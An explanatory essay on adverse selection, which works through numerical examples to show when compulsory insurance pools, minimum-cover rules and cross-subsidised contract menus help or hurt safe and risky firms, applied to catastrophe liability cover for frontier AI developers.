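# Compulsory insurance pools for firms whose riskiness cannot be observed, and their use for frontier AI liability

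## What goes wrong when insurers cannot tell safe firms from risky ones?

A compulsory insurance pool is a scheme in which the law requires every firm in an industry to carry insurance and the firms share the cost of one another's losses. The best-known similar schemes are in health insurance and nuclear power. More recently, the idea has come up for companies that train the most capable AI models, because they could face damages claims far larger than any one insurer will cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes that governments require these companies to insure against catastrophes, ideally through an insurer they own together. One economic argument for compulsion starts from the problem that buyers of voluntary insurance often know more about the risk than sellers do.

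### Premiums, pools and hidden risk

An insurance buyer pays a premium, usually once a year, and the insurer pays the buyer's losses up to an agreed limit. Liability insurance covers damages the buyer owes to people it has harmed. A premium is fair when it equals the buyer's expected insured loss, which is the chance of the loss multiplied by its size. A firm with a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion has an expected annual loss of $100 million, which is also its fair premium for full cover. Real premiums also include the insurer's expenses and its cost of holding capital, which the arithmetic below excludes.

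Most buyers will pay somewhat more than the fair premium because they dislike risk, though this is less obvious for companies than for households. Trout treats firms as typically indifferent to risk itself, and argues that large firms buy insurance partly because insurers are good at preventing losses and handling claims. Whatever its reason for buying, each firm has a maximum it will pay, and much of what follows depends on the gap between that maximum and the firm's fair premium.

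Suppose some firms are safe and others risky, and each firm knows which it is but the insurer does not. If both types hold the same contract at the same price, economists call the outcome pooling. If each type picks a different contract and so reveals itself, they call it separation. Adverse selection is the tendency of riskier buyers to buy more cover when premiums do not reflect their risk. Moral hazard is a separate problem, in which a firm takes less care after buying cover because someone else now bears its losses.

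### Two kinds of firm and one price

Suppose an industry has equal numbers of safe and risky firms. Each year, a safe firm has a 1% chance of incurring a $10 billion liability, and a risky firm has a 3% chance, so their fair premiums are $100 million and $300 million. An insurer that cannot tell them apart has to charge every firm the average, $200 million. Half of a safe firm's premium then covers its own expected losses, and the other half is a cross-subsidy to a risky firm.

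Now suppose a safe firm will pay at most $150 million for cover. At a premium of $200 million, it drops out. The insurer is left with only risky firms, which cost it $300 million each on average, so it raises the premium to $300 million. Risky firms then pay what they would have paid if everyone had known their type. Safe firms go uninsured, although each would have paid up to $150 million for cover that an insurer could have provided for $100 million. The $50 million difference is lost for each safe firm every year, and nobody else gains it. If an uninsured safe firm does cause the harm, its victims' compensation depends on the firm's assets.

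Safe firms stay as long as no more than a quarter of the firms are risky. If a share *s* of the firms is risky, the pooled premium in millions of dollars is 100 + 200*s*, which reaches 150, the most a safe firm will pay, when *s* is one quarter.

The argument also depends on insurers being unable to tell which firms are risky. Bet On It's *A Closer Look at Adverse Selection and Mandatory Insurance* works through a household version of the same example, then objects that it describes few actual markets, since car insurers can identify high-risk drivers and do not want to cover them at a loss. An insurer that can tell which firm is risky charges it $300 million and keeps the safe firm's price at $100 million. How much an underwriter (the person who decides which risks an insurer accepts, and at what price) can find out before selling a policy is therefore an empirical question for each industry.

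### Akerlof's unravelling

The general argument comes from Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), whose main example is used cars. Only sellers know the quality of their cars. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and a car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer. At any price *p* up to 2, only owners whose cars are worth less than *p* will sell, so the average car on offer has quality *p*/2. That car is worth 0.75*p* to a buyer, so nobody will pay *p*. Lowering the price does not help, because the owners of the better cars still on offer then withdraw them. No car is sold at any price, even though every car is worth more to buyers than to its owner.

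When insurers charge every firm the same premium, the safer firms may leave, which pushes the premium up for the rest. Suppose five firms have yearly chances of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of losing $10 billion, and each will pay up to 10% more than its fair premium. The average fair premium is $300 million. The 1% and 2% firms will pay at most $110 million and $220 million, so they leave, and the average for the remaining three rises to $400 million. The 3% firm will pay only $330 million, so it leaves too. The premium rises to $450 million, just above the $440 million that the 4% firm would pay. Only the riskiest firm stays, paying $500 million.

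Akerlof used this mechanism to explain why Americans over 65 had trouble buying medical insurance before Medicare. Raising the premium to match the risk did not work, because a higher premium left a sicker group of applicants. A 1956 survey found that 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, but only 31% of those over 65 did. The drop fits the theory, but retirement could also explain it, since most medical cover came through group policies at work, which people lose when they retire. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) shows the mechanism more clearly, though only in a simulated market for insuring AI agents. When all customers faced the same price, the low-risk ones left and the premium rose toward the cost of covering the high-risk ones.

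How far can this go? Hendren (2014), in *Unraveling versus Unraveling*, gives the exact condition for a market with no trade at all. Let *w* be a buyer's wealth, *l* the possible loss, *p* its probability, *u*′ the value of one more dollar at a given level of wealth, and *m* the average loss probability among all buyers at least as risky as this one. Trade disappears if and only if, for every buyer who is not certain to suffer the loss,

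*p*/(1 − *p*) × *u*′(*w* − *l*)/*u*′(*w*) ≤ *m*/(1 − *m*).

The left side is what the buyer would pay for a first dollar of cover, and the right side is what that dollar costs an insurer that also attracts every riskier buyer. If there are only two types of buyer and the risky type is not certain to suffer a loss, the condition always fails, because risk-averse risky buyers will at least insure among themselves. This is why the $300 million policy is still sold in the example above.

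### Competing on the amount of cover

Akerlof's traders face one product at one price. Insurers can also choose how much cover to sell, and Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, worked out what competition does then. Their customer has wealth *W* and may suffer a loss *d* with probability *p*. A contract takes a premium *a* if no accident happens and pays *b*, net of the premium, if one does. The customer's expected utility is

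(1 − *p*)*U*(*W* − *a*) + *pU*(*W* − *d* + *b*),

where *U* rises ever more slowly with money, which is what makes the customer risk-averse. The insurer's expected profit is (1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*. Customers differ only in *p*, and each may hold only one contract. An equilibrium is a set of contracts such that none loses money on average and no rival can add another that would at least break even while the existing ones stay on sale. Rothschild and Stiglitz restrict the model to risks that an insurer can diversify, and name nuclear war, floods and plagues as risks that fall outside it.

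Suppose each uninsured firm bears a burden of risk on top of its expected loss. The safe firm's burden is $50 million, which is why it would pay up to $150 million for full cover. The risky firm's is $150 million, because the variance of its losses is about three times as large. Suppose also that the burden is proportional to the square of the share of losses left uncovered, so a half-insured firm bears a quarter of it.

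A pool that looks stable can lose its safe firms to a rival insurer. Say one firm in five is risky, and every firm buys full cover for $140 million. A rival then offers $9 billion of cover for $120 million. By switching, a safe firm would save $20 million in premium and take on an expected loss of $10 million, plus a cost of about $0.5 million for bearing the extra risk, so it switches. A risky firm would save the same $20 million but take on an expected loss of $30 million, so it stays. The rival collects $120 million from each safe firm and expects to pay out $90 million. The original insurer is left with only the risky firms, collecting $140 million from each and expecting to pay out $300 million.

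The rival could attract only the safe firms without knowing which firms were safe, because the last billion of cover was worth less to them than to risky firms. In this model that is true at every pooled contract, so a rival can always offer a policy with slightly less cover and a slightly lower premium that only safe firms prefer. Dionne, Fombaron and Mimra (2023), in *Adverse Selection in Insurance*, call this cream-skimming.

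So if an equilibrium exists, the two types must hold different contracts, and competition pushes the price of each contract down to the fair price. Risky firms get full cover for $300 million. Safe firms would like full cover for $100 million, but an insurer cannot sell that, because the risky firms would buy it too. The insurer has to reduce the safe firms' cover until a risky firm no longer gains by taking their contract. With the numbers above, safe firms end up with one third of full cover, which is $3.33 billion for $33 million.

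| Yearly cost, $ million | Premium | Expected uncovered loss | Burden of risk | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risky firm, full cover | 300 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Risky firm, one-third cover | 33 | 200 | 67 | 300 |
| Safe firm, one-third cover | 33 | 67 | 22 | 122 |
| Safe firm, no cover | 0 | 100 | 50 | 150 |

The safe firm pays a fair price per dollar of cover and is better off than with no insurance. But two-thirds of its potential loss is uninsured, which leaves it $22 million a year worse off than if it could prove it was safe. Risky firms gain nothing from this, since they pay the same $300 million they would if no safe firms existed. Rothschild and Stiglitz call the harm "completely dissipative" because the presence of risky firms hurts the safe ones and helps no one.

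### When no equilibrium exists

The safe firm's contract depends on the two loss probabilities and on how much the risky firm dislikes risk but, as Dionne and colleagues point out, not on how many risky firms there are. A pooled premium, by contrast, falls as risky firms become rarer.

Suppose only one firm in ten is risky. Full cover for everyone now costs $120 million per firm, less than the $122 million that a safe firm bears under separation. A rival can offer full cover at $121 million, attract both types and make a profit, so the separating contracts fail. But the rival's pool fails too, because another insurer can draw away the safe firms by selling $9 billion of cover for about $101 million, leaving the pool with the risky firms and a loss. In this example, no set of contracts lasts when fewer than about one firm in eight is risky, or one in six if a rival may sell two contracts together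 and use the profit on one to cover the loss on the other. Rothschild and Stiglitz note that the same result can occur when the types' risks are close together or when buyers find partial cover especially costly. With a continuous range of loss probabilities, an equilibrium never exists.

The Rothschild-Stiglitz failure differs from Akerlof's, and Hendren proves that the two cannot occur together. Akerlof's market is empty because no buyer will pay the average cost of the worse risks. In the Rothschild-Stiglitz market, safe firms are willing to subsidise risky ones in exchange for fuller cover, but the contract that would let them do so cannot survive competition. A mandate has the most obvious appeal in this second case, since both types of firm could gain from a pool that insurers cannot sustain on their own.

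Many insurance markets work despite adverse selection, so the non-existence of an equilibrium does not imply that premiums will never settle. Dionne and colleagues report that economists still have no agreed model of how these markets work. The outcome depends largely on how a cream-skimming insurer expects its rivals to respond. If it expects them to withdraw the pooled contract once that contract loses money, it also expects the risky firms to come to it for cover, and it may decide not to lure safe firms out of the pool. The economist Charles Wilson built an equilibrium on this idea in the 1970s. Rothschild and Stiglitz doubted that any single insurer in a competitive market would think so far ahead. In later work, Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko found that an equilibrium always exists once insurers and customers can choose what to disclose about the contracts they hold. In that equilibrium,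 everyone buys a pooled contract, and risky customers also buy extra cover that is not disclosed.

### Why frontier AI developers fit the description

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, hold most of the evidence about how dangerous their systems are. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists internal uses, evaluation results and incident reports as information that overseers need and that developers have commercial reasons to guard. Underwriters need much the same information, and they have no long record of claims to use instead. Developers' own knowledge is limited too. According to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, Anthropic concedes that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior". Insurers can still face adverse selection, because Rothschild and Stiglitz's model requires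 only that buyers' estimates of their own risk be right on average. We cannot tell from today's thin market how much of the problem is adverse selection. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, from October 2026, compares potential liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars with a Munich Re policy for AI errors that is capped at $50 million. Insurers would hesitate over a gap of that size even if they knew exactly which developers were safe.

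## Why does compulsion make a single pool possible, and who pays for it?

In the example with equal numbers of safe and risky firms, the pool failed because safe firms could leave it. Full cover cost $200 million, while going uninsured cost a safe firm only $150 million. A mandate is a law that requires every firm to insure. If it requires full cover, safe firms cannot leave, and insurers can charge everyone $200 million. One safe and one risky firm then pay $400 million between them, which is what insurers expect to pay out for the two.

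A buyer will join a voluntary scheme only if it prefers the scheme to its best alternative, a condition economists call a participation constraint. Joining the voluntary pool would have left the safe firm $50 million worse off than its best alternative, so the mandate costs the firm $50 million.

| Yearly cost, $ million | Voluntary | Compulsory | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe firm | 150 | 200 | +50 |
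| Risky firm | 300 | 200 | −100 |
| Both together | 450 | 400 | −50 |

The two firms together save $50 million because the safe firm no longer carries its burden of risk. The risky firm gets all of that saving, plus $50 million from the safe firm. In Bet On It's household example, the mandate likewise leaves each low-risk buyer $160 worse off and each high-risk buyer $190 better off.

The saving is smaller if safe firms could have bought some cover in a voluntary market. Under the separate contracts that Rothschild and Stiglitz describe, a safe firm bears $122 million a year. A full-cover mandate then costs it $78 million, and the net saving falls to $22 million.

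### A penalty that nobody pays

A large enough fine for being uninsured can have the same effect as requiring insurance. If the fine is *F* million dollars, a safe firm that stays out bears 150 + *F*, so it accepts the $200 million premium if *F* is at least 50. More generally, if a share *s* of firms are risky, the pooled premium is 100 + 200*s* and the fine has to be at least 200*s* − 50. When four firms in five are risky, that is $110 million.

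If the fine is large enough, every firm insures, so nobody pays it. Premiums exactly cover expected losses, so the scheme balances its budget without outside money.

A fine of exactly $50 million is only just enough to keep safe firms in the pool, and it may not bring them back once they have left. Suppose insurers charge $300 million because only risky firms are buying. A safe firm facing a $60 million fine would rather pay the fine and bear its own expected losses, for a total of $210 million. But an insurer could then offer cover at $205 million, attract every firm, and pay out only $200 million per firm on average. If no insurer will try this, the fine has to reach $150 million before safe firms will buy at $300 million.

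### Why a uniform subsidy cancels out

A regulator could not replace compulsion with a subsidy funded by an equal levy on the firms that receive it, because each firm would get back only what it paid. Suppose the regulator pays every firm $50 million and charges every firm a $50 million levy. An insured firm still bears 200 + 50 − 50 = $200 million, and an uninsured safe firm still bears 150 + 50 − 50 = $150 million, so safe firms leave as before. The payments also cancel if only insured firms pay the levy and receive the subsidy.

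The levy and the subsidy no longer cancel out if every firm pays the levy but only insured firms receive the subsidy. Staying out then costs a safe firm $200 million, the same as insuring, so the levy is in effect a $50 million fine for not insuring. Once every firm insures, the subsidy again returns each firm's levy, and safe firms still pay $100 million more than their fair premium.

A taxpayer subsidy of $50 million per firm would cut the net price to $150 million and bring safe firms in without a mandate. But for each pair of one safe and one risky firm, taxpayers would spend $100 million to remove a $50 million burden, and half of the money would go to the risky firm, which would have bought cover anyway.

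### How much cover the law has to require

A law that only requires firms to hold some insurance does not keep safe firms in the pool. If the pool charges every firm $200 million for full cover, a rival insurer can attract the safe firms, and only them, by offering $9 billion of cover for $180 million. Every firm is still insured, as the law requires, but the market ends up with the same separate contracts as before the mandate.

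*Minimum coverage regulation in insurance markets* (McFadden, Noton and Olivella, 2015) adds a legal minimum amount of cover to the Rothschild-Stiglitz model. In the model, everyone must buy one policy. At least three insurers compete, each selling a single contract, and none may turn a customer away or withdraw its offer. If the minimum is high enough, the only equilibrium is a pool in which insurers break even and safe buyers subsidise risky ones.

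Suppose the minimum is $5 billion, half of the possible loss. In the pool, every firm buys exactly that much for $100 million. An insurer has four ways to depart from this contract, and all of them fail:

- If it cuts the price, it attracts both types and loses money on average.
- If it raises the price, it loses all its customers.
- If it cuts the cover, which is how a rival would normally pick out the safe firms, it breaks the law.
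- If it sells more cover, it also loses money. A risky firm would pay up to $143.5 million for $6 billion of cover, but it costs the insurer $180 million. A safe firm would pay at most $114.5 million, less than the $120 million average cost of serving both types.

Separate contracts fail at this minimum too. Insurers would have to charge $112.5 million for the safe firms' policy to keep risky firms from taking it. The insurer that serves the risky firms makes no profit on them. It could instead offer everyone the same $5 billion of cover for $112 million and pay out an average of only $100 million per firm. Competition would then push the price down to $100 million.

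A lower minimum, say $4 billion, has a quite different effect. Risky firms can still buy full cover for $300 million, and they will prefer it as long as the $4 billion policy costs at least $66 million. The fair premium for a safe firm is only $40 million, so at $66 million insurers make $26 million on each one. A rival that charged $65 million would attract risky firms as well, so its average payout would be $80 million and it would lose money. Without the minimum, the rival could keep risky firms away by offering a little less cover. The minimum prevents this way of picking out safe firms, so insurers can't compete for them.

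With three insurers, a worse equilibrium is also possible, in which risky firms pay $326 million for full cover and safe firms pay $92 million for $4 billion of cover. One insurer serves all the risky firms, the other two share the safe ones, and all three earn the same profit. If an insurer cut the $92 million price, it would attract the risky firms and its profit would fall. If it instead took over selling full cover to the risky firms, it would earn no more than it does already. Both types of firm are worse off than with no regulation. A safe firm bears $170 million, compared with $150 million if it were uninsured, so it buys cover only because of the mandate. McFadden and colleagues describe this as everyone subsidising the insurers. More insurers would reduce the overcharge on risky firms, but safe firms would still pay at least $26 million too much.

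| Minimum cover | Outcome | Safe firm's yearly cost, $ million | Risky firm's yearly cost, $ million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Separate contracts | 122 | 300 |
| $4 billion | Separate contracts, insurers profit | 144 to 170 | 300 to 326 |
| $5 billion | Pool | 162.5 | 287.5 |
| $7 billion | Pool | 174.5 | 243.5 |
| $10 billion | Pool | 200 | 200 |

In this example the pool forms once the minimum passes about $4.5 billion, but it is inefficient at that level. At $5 billion, the law costs each safe firm about $40 million and gives each risky firm $12.5 million. Most of the difference benefits no one, because risky firms that used to have full cover now have half. The two types together bear less risk than they did under separate contracts only if the minimum is above about $6.7 billion.

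These results depend on each insurer selling only one contract. If insurers may offer several and the minimum is low, the model has no equilibrium. McFadden and colleagues defend the assumption with data on Medicare drug plans, where many insurers specialise. In Maine and New Hampshire in 2010, specialised insurers had about 95% of the customers. McFadden and colleagues also cite a 2004 study by the economist Amy Finkelstein of minimum standards for private policies that supplement Medicare. Buying those policies was voluntary, and the standards caused a substantial fall in enrolment, as the theory predicts when the law sets a minimum but doesn't require people to buy insurance.

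### Compulsory basic cover with private top-ups

A mandate can also cover only part of the loss and let firms buy more cover privately. Charles Wilson showed in 1977 that this can leave both safe and risky buyers better off, which economists call a Pareto improvement. Finkelstein (2002), in *When Can Partial Public Insurance Produce Pareto Improvements?*, explains Wilson's argument and disputes the usual reading of it.

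Insurers in Wilson's model expect rivals to withdraw any policy that starts losing money, and each customer may hold only one private policy. Under these assumptions, the private market sometimes pools without compulsion. Suppose one firm in ten is risky, and full cover of $10 billion would cost $120 million at the pooled rate. At that rate, safe firms prefer $8 billion of cover, so insurers sell every firm that amount for $96 million. Both types would like to insure the last $2 billion at their own fair price, but they cannot add a second policy.

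If the government makes the $8 billion policy compulsory and allows private top-ups, risky firms insure the remaining $2 billion for $60 million. Safe firms can buy only about $0.23 billion more at their own fair price, since a larger top-up would attract the risky firms. Both types gain, though safe firms gain very little.

| Yearly cost, $ million, with one firm in ten risky | Safe firm | Risky firm |
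| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate contracts | 122.2 | 300 |
| Wilson's private pool, $8 billion of cover | 118.0 | 162 |
| Compulsory $8 billion, private top-ups | 117.6 | 156 |
| Several private policies per firm, no government | 117.1 | 182 |
| Compulsory full cover | 120.0 | 120 |

Finkelstein argues that the gain comes from letting buyers hold two policies, not from compulsion. She proves that an optional government policy leads to the same result, as long as the government withdraws it if it loses money. Suppose the $8 billion policy is optional, and a rival offers the same cover for $93 million to buyers who hold no other policy. Safe firms switch and risky firms stay. The government then collects $96 million from each risky firm but expects to pay out $240 million for each, so it withdraws its policy. The risky firms move to the rival, raising its average payout to $96 million, so the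 rival loses money too. An insurer that can foresee this will not make the offer.

Private insurers could offer a pooled policy without government compulsion if customers could hold several policies. Finkelstein shows that the market then reaches a second-best outcome, meaning that a regulator who cannot see which customers are risky could not help one type without hurting the other. In the example, firms would share a pooled policy of about $6.5 billion and top it up separately. Compared with this, a compulsory $8 billion policy would cost safe firms $0.4 million more and save risky firms $26 million, so it would only redistribute money from safe firms to risky ones.

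Her argument holds only if insurers anticipate what the government will do next. A rival that ignores this expects to make $13 million on each safe firm, so it makes the $93 million offer and the optional policy fails. A compulsory policy survives either way, because safe firms cannot drop it. Compulsion is therefore needed in the market that Rothschild and Stiglitz describe, but not in Wilson's.

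Dahlby's *Adverse selection and Pareto improvements through compulsory insurance* (1981) also argued for compulsory cover. Attar, Mariotti and Salanié's *Regulating Insurance Markets* (2021) cites it, alongside Wilson's work, as showing that compulsory basic cover, with competition for additional cover, can reach a second-best outcome.

A compulsory basic policy can help safe firms even when the private market would have sold separate contracts to safe and risky firms. Suppose three firms in twenty are risky, and the law makes every firm buy $2 billion of cover for $26 million. A risky firm's yearly cost falls from $300 million to $266 million, which makes it less tempted to pass as safe. Insurers can then sell safe firms more cover, about $4.4 billion in total instead of $3.3 billion. The extra cover is worth slightly more to a safe firm than the subsidy it pays, so its cost falls from $122.2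 million to $121.8 million. Once more than one firm in six is risky, no basic policy of this kind helps safe firms, and with equal numbers of each type, any such policy makes them worse off.

Whether Wilson's or Finkelstein's result applies depends partly on whether buyers hold one policy or several. Finkelstein reports that about 5% of American adults with private health insurance in 1996 had more than one plan, while over a quarter of older people with term life insurance held several policies. She expects buyers to hold a single policy where insurers pay claims often, provide services, write yearly contracts, or worry about moral hazard. Liability insurance for firms has features of both groups. Claims are rare, which makes it easy to hold several policies, but moral hazard gives each insurer a reason to limit what a firm buys elsewhere.

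All of this assumes that insurers can see a customer's total cover. If they cannot, risky firms can add any cheap top-up meant for safe firms to the cover they already hold. In the example with one risky firm in ten, safe firms would stop at $8 billion and only risky firms would buy more. Attar and colleagues argue that a regulator who cannot see or prevent such purchases cannot efficiently redistribute further. They would have the regulator ban insurers from selling any contract at a loss and let customers choose how much to buy.

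### Does a mandate only move money?

The obvious objection to a compulsory pool is that it makes safe firms subsidise risky ones. Economists have recognised this kind of transfer since at least 1963, when Kenneth Arrow remarked that equal health premiums redistribute income from people unlikely to fall ill to people likely to (quoted by Dionne and colleagues).

A teaching example from MIT OpenCourseWare shows how a mandate can create value as well as transfer it. Four equally large groups face a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of losing $10,000, and they value full cover at $2,500, $5,200, $6,800 and $8,500 respectively. A voluntary market unravels until only the riskiest group buys, and each person in it gains $500. A mandate charges everyone $5,000. Each person in the three riskier groups then gains $200, $1,800 or $3,500, while each person in the safest group loses $2,500. The total gain for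 one person from each group rises from $500 to $3,000, but the mandate is not a Pareto improvement because the safest group is worse off. The 40% group is a net payer, since its premium is $1,000 above the fair price, but it still gains because it values cover at more than $5,000.

If a safe firm's only alternative is to go without insurance, a mandate that changes its decision always hurts it, because it would have bought the policy voluntarily if it were worth the price. A safe firm can gain from a mandate only if competition would have broken up a pool that it wanted to join. With one firm in ten risky, safe firms prefer compulsory full cover to separate contracts, but each would leave the pool if a rival insurer offered it a better contract, so they benefit from a law that stops all of them from leaving. In this example, they gain as long as fewer than one firm in nine is risky. *Public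 versus Private Insurance* (Hindriks, 2000) finds that a majority of voters can likewise prefer compulsory public insurance even when the median voter ends up subsidising riskier people. But if the private market would have pooled as Wilson describes, safe firms bear only $118 million without a mandate, and full compulsory cover makes them worse off.

The net gain also depends on firms disliking risk. If they are indifferent to it, as Trout assumes is typical, and insurance brings no other benefit, a safe firm values full cover at its fair premium of $100 million. A compulsory $200 million premium then leaves the safe firm $100 million worse off and a risky firm $100 million better off, with no net gain. Compulsion would need another justification, such as making sure victims get paid. Bet On It points out that compulsory car insurance exists mainly to get high-risk drivers insured, whereas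 the theory of adverse selection implies it should target low-risk drivers.

McFadden, Noton and Olivella (2012) conclude in *Remedies for Sick Insurance* that rules on what a health policy must cover are likely to matter more for the American insurance exchanges than a mandate to enrol. They add that the mandate may not be critical if those rules are well designed.

When a mandate produces a net gain, the winners could in principle compensate the losers. In the example with equal numbers of each type, a risky firm gains $100 million, so it could cover a safe firm's $50 million loss and keep $50 million. But the regulator does not know which firms to bill, and if it charges and pays every firm the same amount, the payments cancel.

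## Which transfers can a regulator make if it cannot see who is risky?

A regulator that cannot see which firms are risky can base a transfer only on what it does observe: the policy a firm buys, the claims it makes, or what it reports about itself. It cannot compensate safe firms by offering each of them $50 million a year, because risky firms would apply for the money too.

A transfer that depends on claims is a form of insurance. Take the industry with equal numbers of safe and risky firms, where each year a safe firm has a 1% chance of incurring a $10 billion liability and a risky firm has a 3% chance. Suppose the regulator charges every firm $20 million a year and pays $1 billion to any firm that incurs the liability. A safe firm expects to get back $10 million a year and a risky firm $30 million, so on average each safe firm transfers $10 million a year to a risky one. Requiring every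 firm to buy $1 billion of cover at the pooled price would have the same effect. To transfer money from risky firms to safe ones, the regulator would have to charge firms that suffer losses, which would reduce their cover.

Firms' reports of their own riskiness are no use on their own unless the regulator can check them against later events. If calling itself risky earned a firm a payment and changed nothing else, every firm would do it. The regulator has to tie the report to something that safe and risky firms value differently, most obviously the amount of cover. A firm that reports being risky then gets a large policy at one price, and a firm that reports being safe gets a small policy at another. The regulator could get the same result by publishing the two policies and letting each firm choose. Economists call the general version of this equivalence the taxation principle.

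### The planner's problem

The usual way to study such menus is to imagine a planner who sees every policy but nobody's type. Let *s* be the share of buyers who are risky. The planner designs contract *A* for safe buyers and contract *B* for risky ones. Write *u*(*A*) for a safe buyer's expected utility under contract *A* and *v*(*A*) for a risky buyer's, and let *π*₁ and *π*₂ be the expected profit on a safe and a risky buyer. The planner's problem is to maximise *u*(*A*) subject to three conditions:

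- *v*(*B*) ≥ *v*(*A*). This is incentive compatibility: a risky buyer must not prefer the contract meant for safe buyers.
- (1 − *s*)*π*₁(*A*) + *sπ*₂(*B*) = 0. This is the balanced budget.
- *v*(*B*) ≥ *F*. This is a floor under the risky buyer's utility.

Safe buyers must not prefer *B* either, but in the cases below they never do. The mandate makes them join, so the problem has no participation constraint for them.

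The budget condition is looser than the one in Rothschild and Stiglitz's market, where each contract had to break even separately. Here contract *B* can lose money as long as the profit on contract *A* covers the loss. The floor *F* is a political choice. Raising it moves the solution from one second-best outcome to another that is better for risky buyers.

### A menu with a subsidy inside it

In papers from 1977 and 1978, Miyazaki, Wilson and Spence studied the solution that is best for safe buyers while leaving risky buyers at least as well off as they would be by themselves, with full cover at their own fair price. *Constrained efficient equilibria in selection markets with continuous types* (Gemmo, Kubitza and Rothschild, 2020) describes the result as a menu of contracts that includes every cross-subsidy from safe to risky buyers that benefits both.

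Safe buyers can gain by paying risky ones, because the payment makes risky buyers less eager to choose the policy meant for safe ones. An example with ordinary expected utility shows how much safe buyers can gain. Every buyer has wealth of 100 and may lose 75 of it. The chance of the loss is 0.2 for a safe buyer and 0.6 for a risky one, so the fair premiums for full cover are 15 and 45. Utility is the square root of wealth, and one buyer in ten is risky.

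Without a subsidy, risky buyers pay 45 for full cover and have wealth of 55 whatever happens, which gives them a utility of 7.42. Safe buyers pay their own fair price, but they can have at most 10.3 of cover before risky buyers would want to switch to their contract. That much cover has a premium of 2.1 and gives safe buyers a utility of 9.07.

To find the best menu with a subsidy, let *X* and *Y* be the square roots of a safe buyer's wealth without and with the loss. The planner wants 0.8*X* + 0.2*Y* to be as large as possible. It gives risky buyers full cover, since that is the cheapest way to provide them with any given utility. A risky buyer who took the safe contract would get 0.4*X* + 0.6*Y*, so contract *B* has to provide that much, which takes wealth equal to its square. Average wealth after expected losses is 85 for a safe buyer and 55 for a risky one, so the budget balances when

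(1 − *s*)(0.8*X*² + 0.2*Y*²) + *s*(0.4*X* + 0.6*Y*)² = 85 − 30*s*.

At the best point on this curve, the ratio of *X* to *Y* is 1 + *s*/2 to 1 − 2*s*. The safe buyer's utility is then the square root of (85 − 30*s*)/(1 − *s*²), and the risky buyer's utility is that amount multiplied by 1 − *s*. When *s* is 0.1, the safe buyer's utility is 9.10 and the risky buyer's is 8.19.

The table compares the outcomes. Each figure in brackets is the certain wealth that would give the same utility, which makes the differences easier to judge.

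| One buyer in ten risky | Safe buyer's cover | Safe buyer's premium | Risky buyer's premium | Safe buyer's utility | Risky buyer's utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No insurance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.00 (81.0) | 7.00 (49.0) |
| Separate contracts, no subsidy | 10.3 | 2.1 | 45.0 | 9.07 (82.3) | 7.42 (55.0) |
| Full cover for everyone at one price | 75 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 9.06 (82.0) | 9.06 (82.0) |
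| Subsidised menu | 36.7 | 8.7 | 32.9 | 9.10 (82.8) | 8.19 (67.1) |

Under the subsidised menu, a safe buyer pays 1.34 more than the fair premium for its 36.7 of cover. Nine such charges add up to the 12.1 discount that one risky buyer gets on full cover. In return, the safe buyer gets more than three times the cover it had under separate contracts.

Safe buyers do best under the subsidised menu, but the full pool removes all of the buyers' risk. Measured as certain wealth, ten buyers together have 795 under separate contracts, 813 under the subsidised menu and 820 in the full pool. A regulator who wanted the largest total would choose the pool, though safe buyers would be slightly worse off than under separate contracts. A regulator who wanted to give risky buyers some protection could instead guarantee them a higher minimum. Guaranteeing them the equivalent of 75, for example, would cost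 each safe buyer 0.2 compared with the subsidised menu.

### When safe buyers stop gaining

Paying 1 to every risky buyer costs each safe buyer *s*/(1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of buyers who are risky. That is 0.11 when one buyer in ten is risky and 1 when half are. In the example, safe buyers gain from the first unit of subsidy if it costs each of them less than about 0.22, which is the case when fewer than about 18% of buyers are risky. Above that share, the best menu for safe buyers is the pair of separate contracts with no subsidy.

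Every example of this kind has such a critical share. Dionne and colleagues report a later result by the economists Keith Crocker and Arthur Snow that the critical share is higher when buyers are more averse to risk, provided their aversion does not increase with wealth. This makes sense because the safe buyer pays for the subsidy in money and gets protection from risk in return, which a more risk-averse buyer values more.

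When half of the buyers are risky, the regulator can still subsidize them, but only by making safe buyers worse off. Suppose it pays 5 to each risky buyer and charges 5 to each safe one. Risky buyers then have the equivalent of 60 instead of 55. Safe buyers get somewhat better cover, which offsets part of the charge, but they fall from 82.3 to 78.7. That is less than the 81 they would have without insurance, so the scheme needs a mandate. If safe buyers could go uninsured, the regulator could pay at most about 1.9 per risky buyer, and it could pay no subsidy if safe buyers could instead buy a private policy at their own fair price.

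Real industries have more than two types of firm. Spence's method for many types sets a floor for each, starting with the riskiest, whose floor is full cover at its own fair price. The floor for every other type is the best it could do in a market containing only itself and the riskier types. In an industry whose firms have loss probabilities of 1% to 5%, the floor for the 3% firm is what it would get from the best menu for the 3%, 4% and 5% firms alone. If a menu gave it less, a new insurer could offer the 3% firm something better and avoid a loss even if the 4% and 5% firms switched too.

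### Taxing one contract to pay for another

The best menu for safe buyers, the Miyazaki-Wilson outcome, is always second-best, meaning that it is efficient in the limited sense that applies when types are hidden. Crocker and Snow (1985) show this in *The efficiency of competitive equilibria in insurance markets with asymmetric information* and present it as the counterpart of the classic theorem that competitive markets are efficient when everyone has the same information. Rothschild and Stiglitz's separate contracts are second-best only if the share of risky buyers is above the critical level.

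But competition may not produce the efficient menu. In the example with one buyer in ten risky, a rival could offer 35 of cover for 8.2. Safe buyers would prefer this to the 36.7 of cover they have for 8.7, while risky buyers would keep their subsidised full cover. The rival would expect to pay out 7 per customer, leaving a profit of 1.2. The original insurer would be left with only the risky buyers, whose discount the safe buyers had been paying for.

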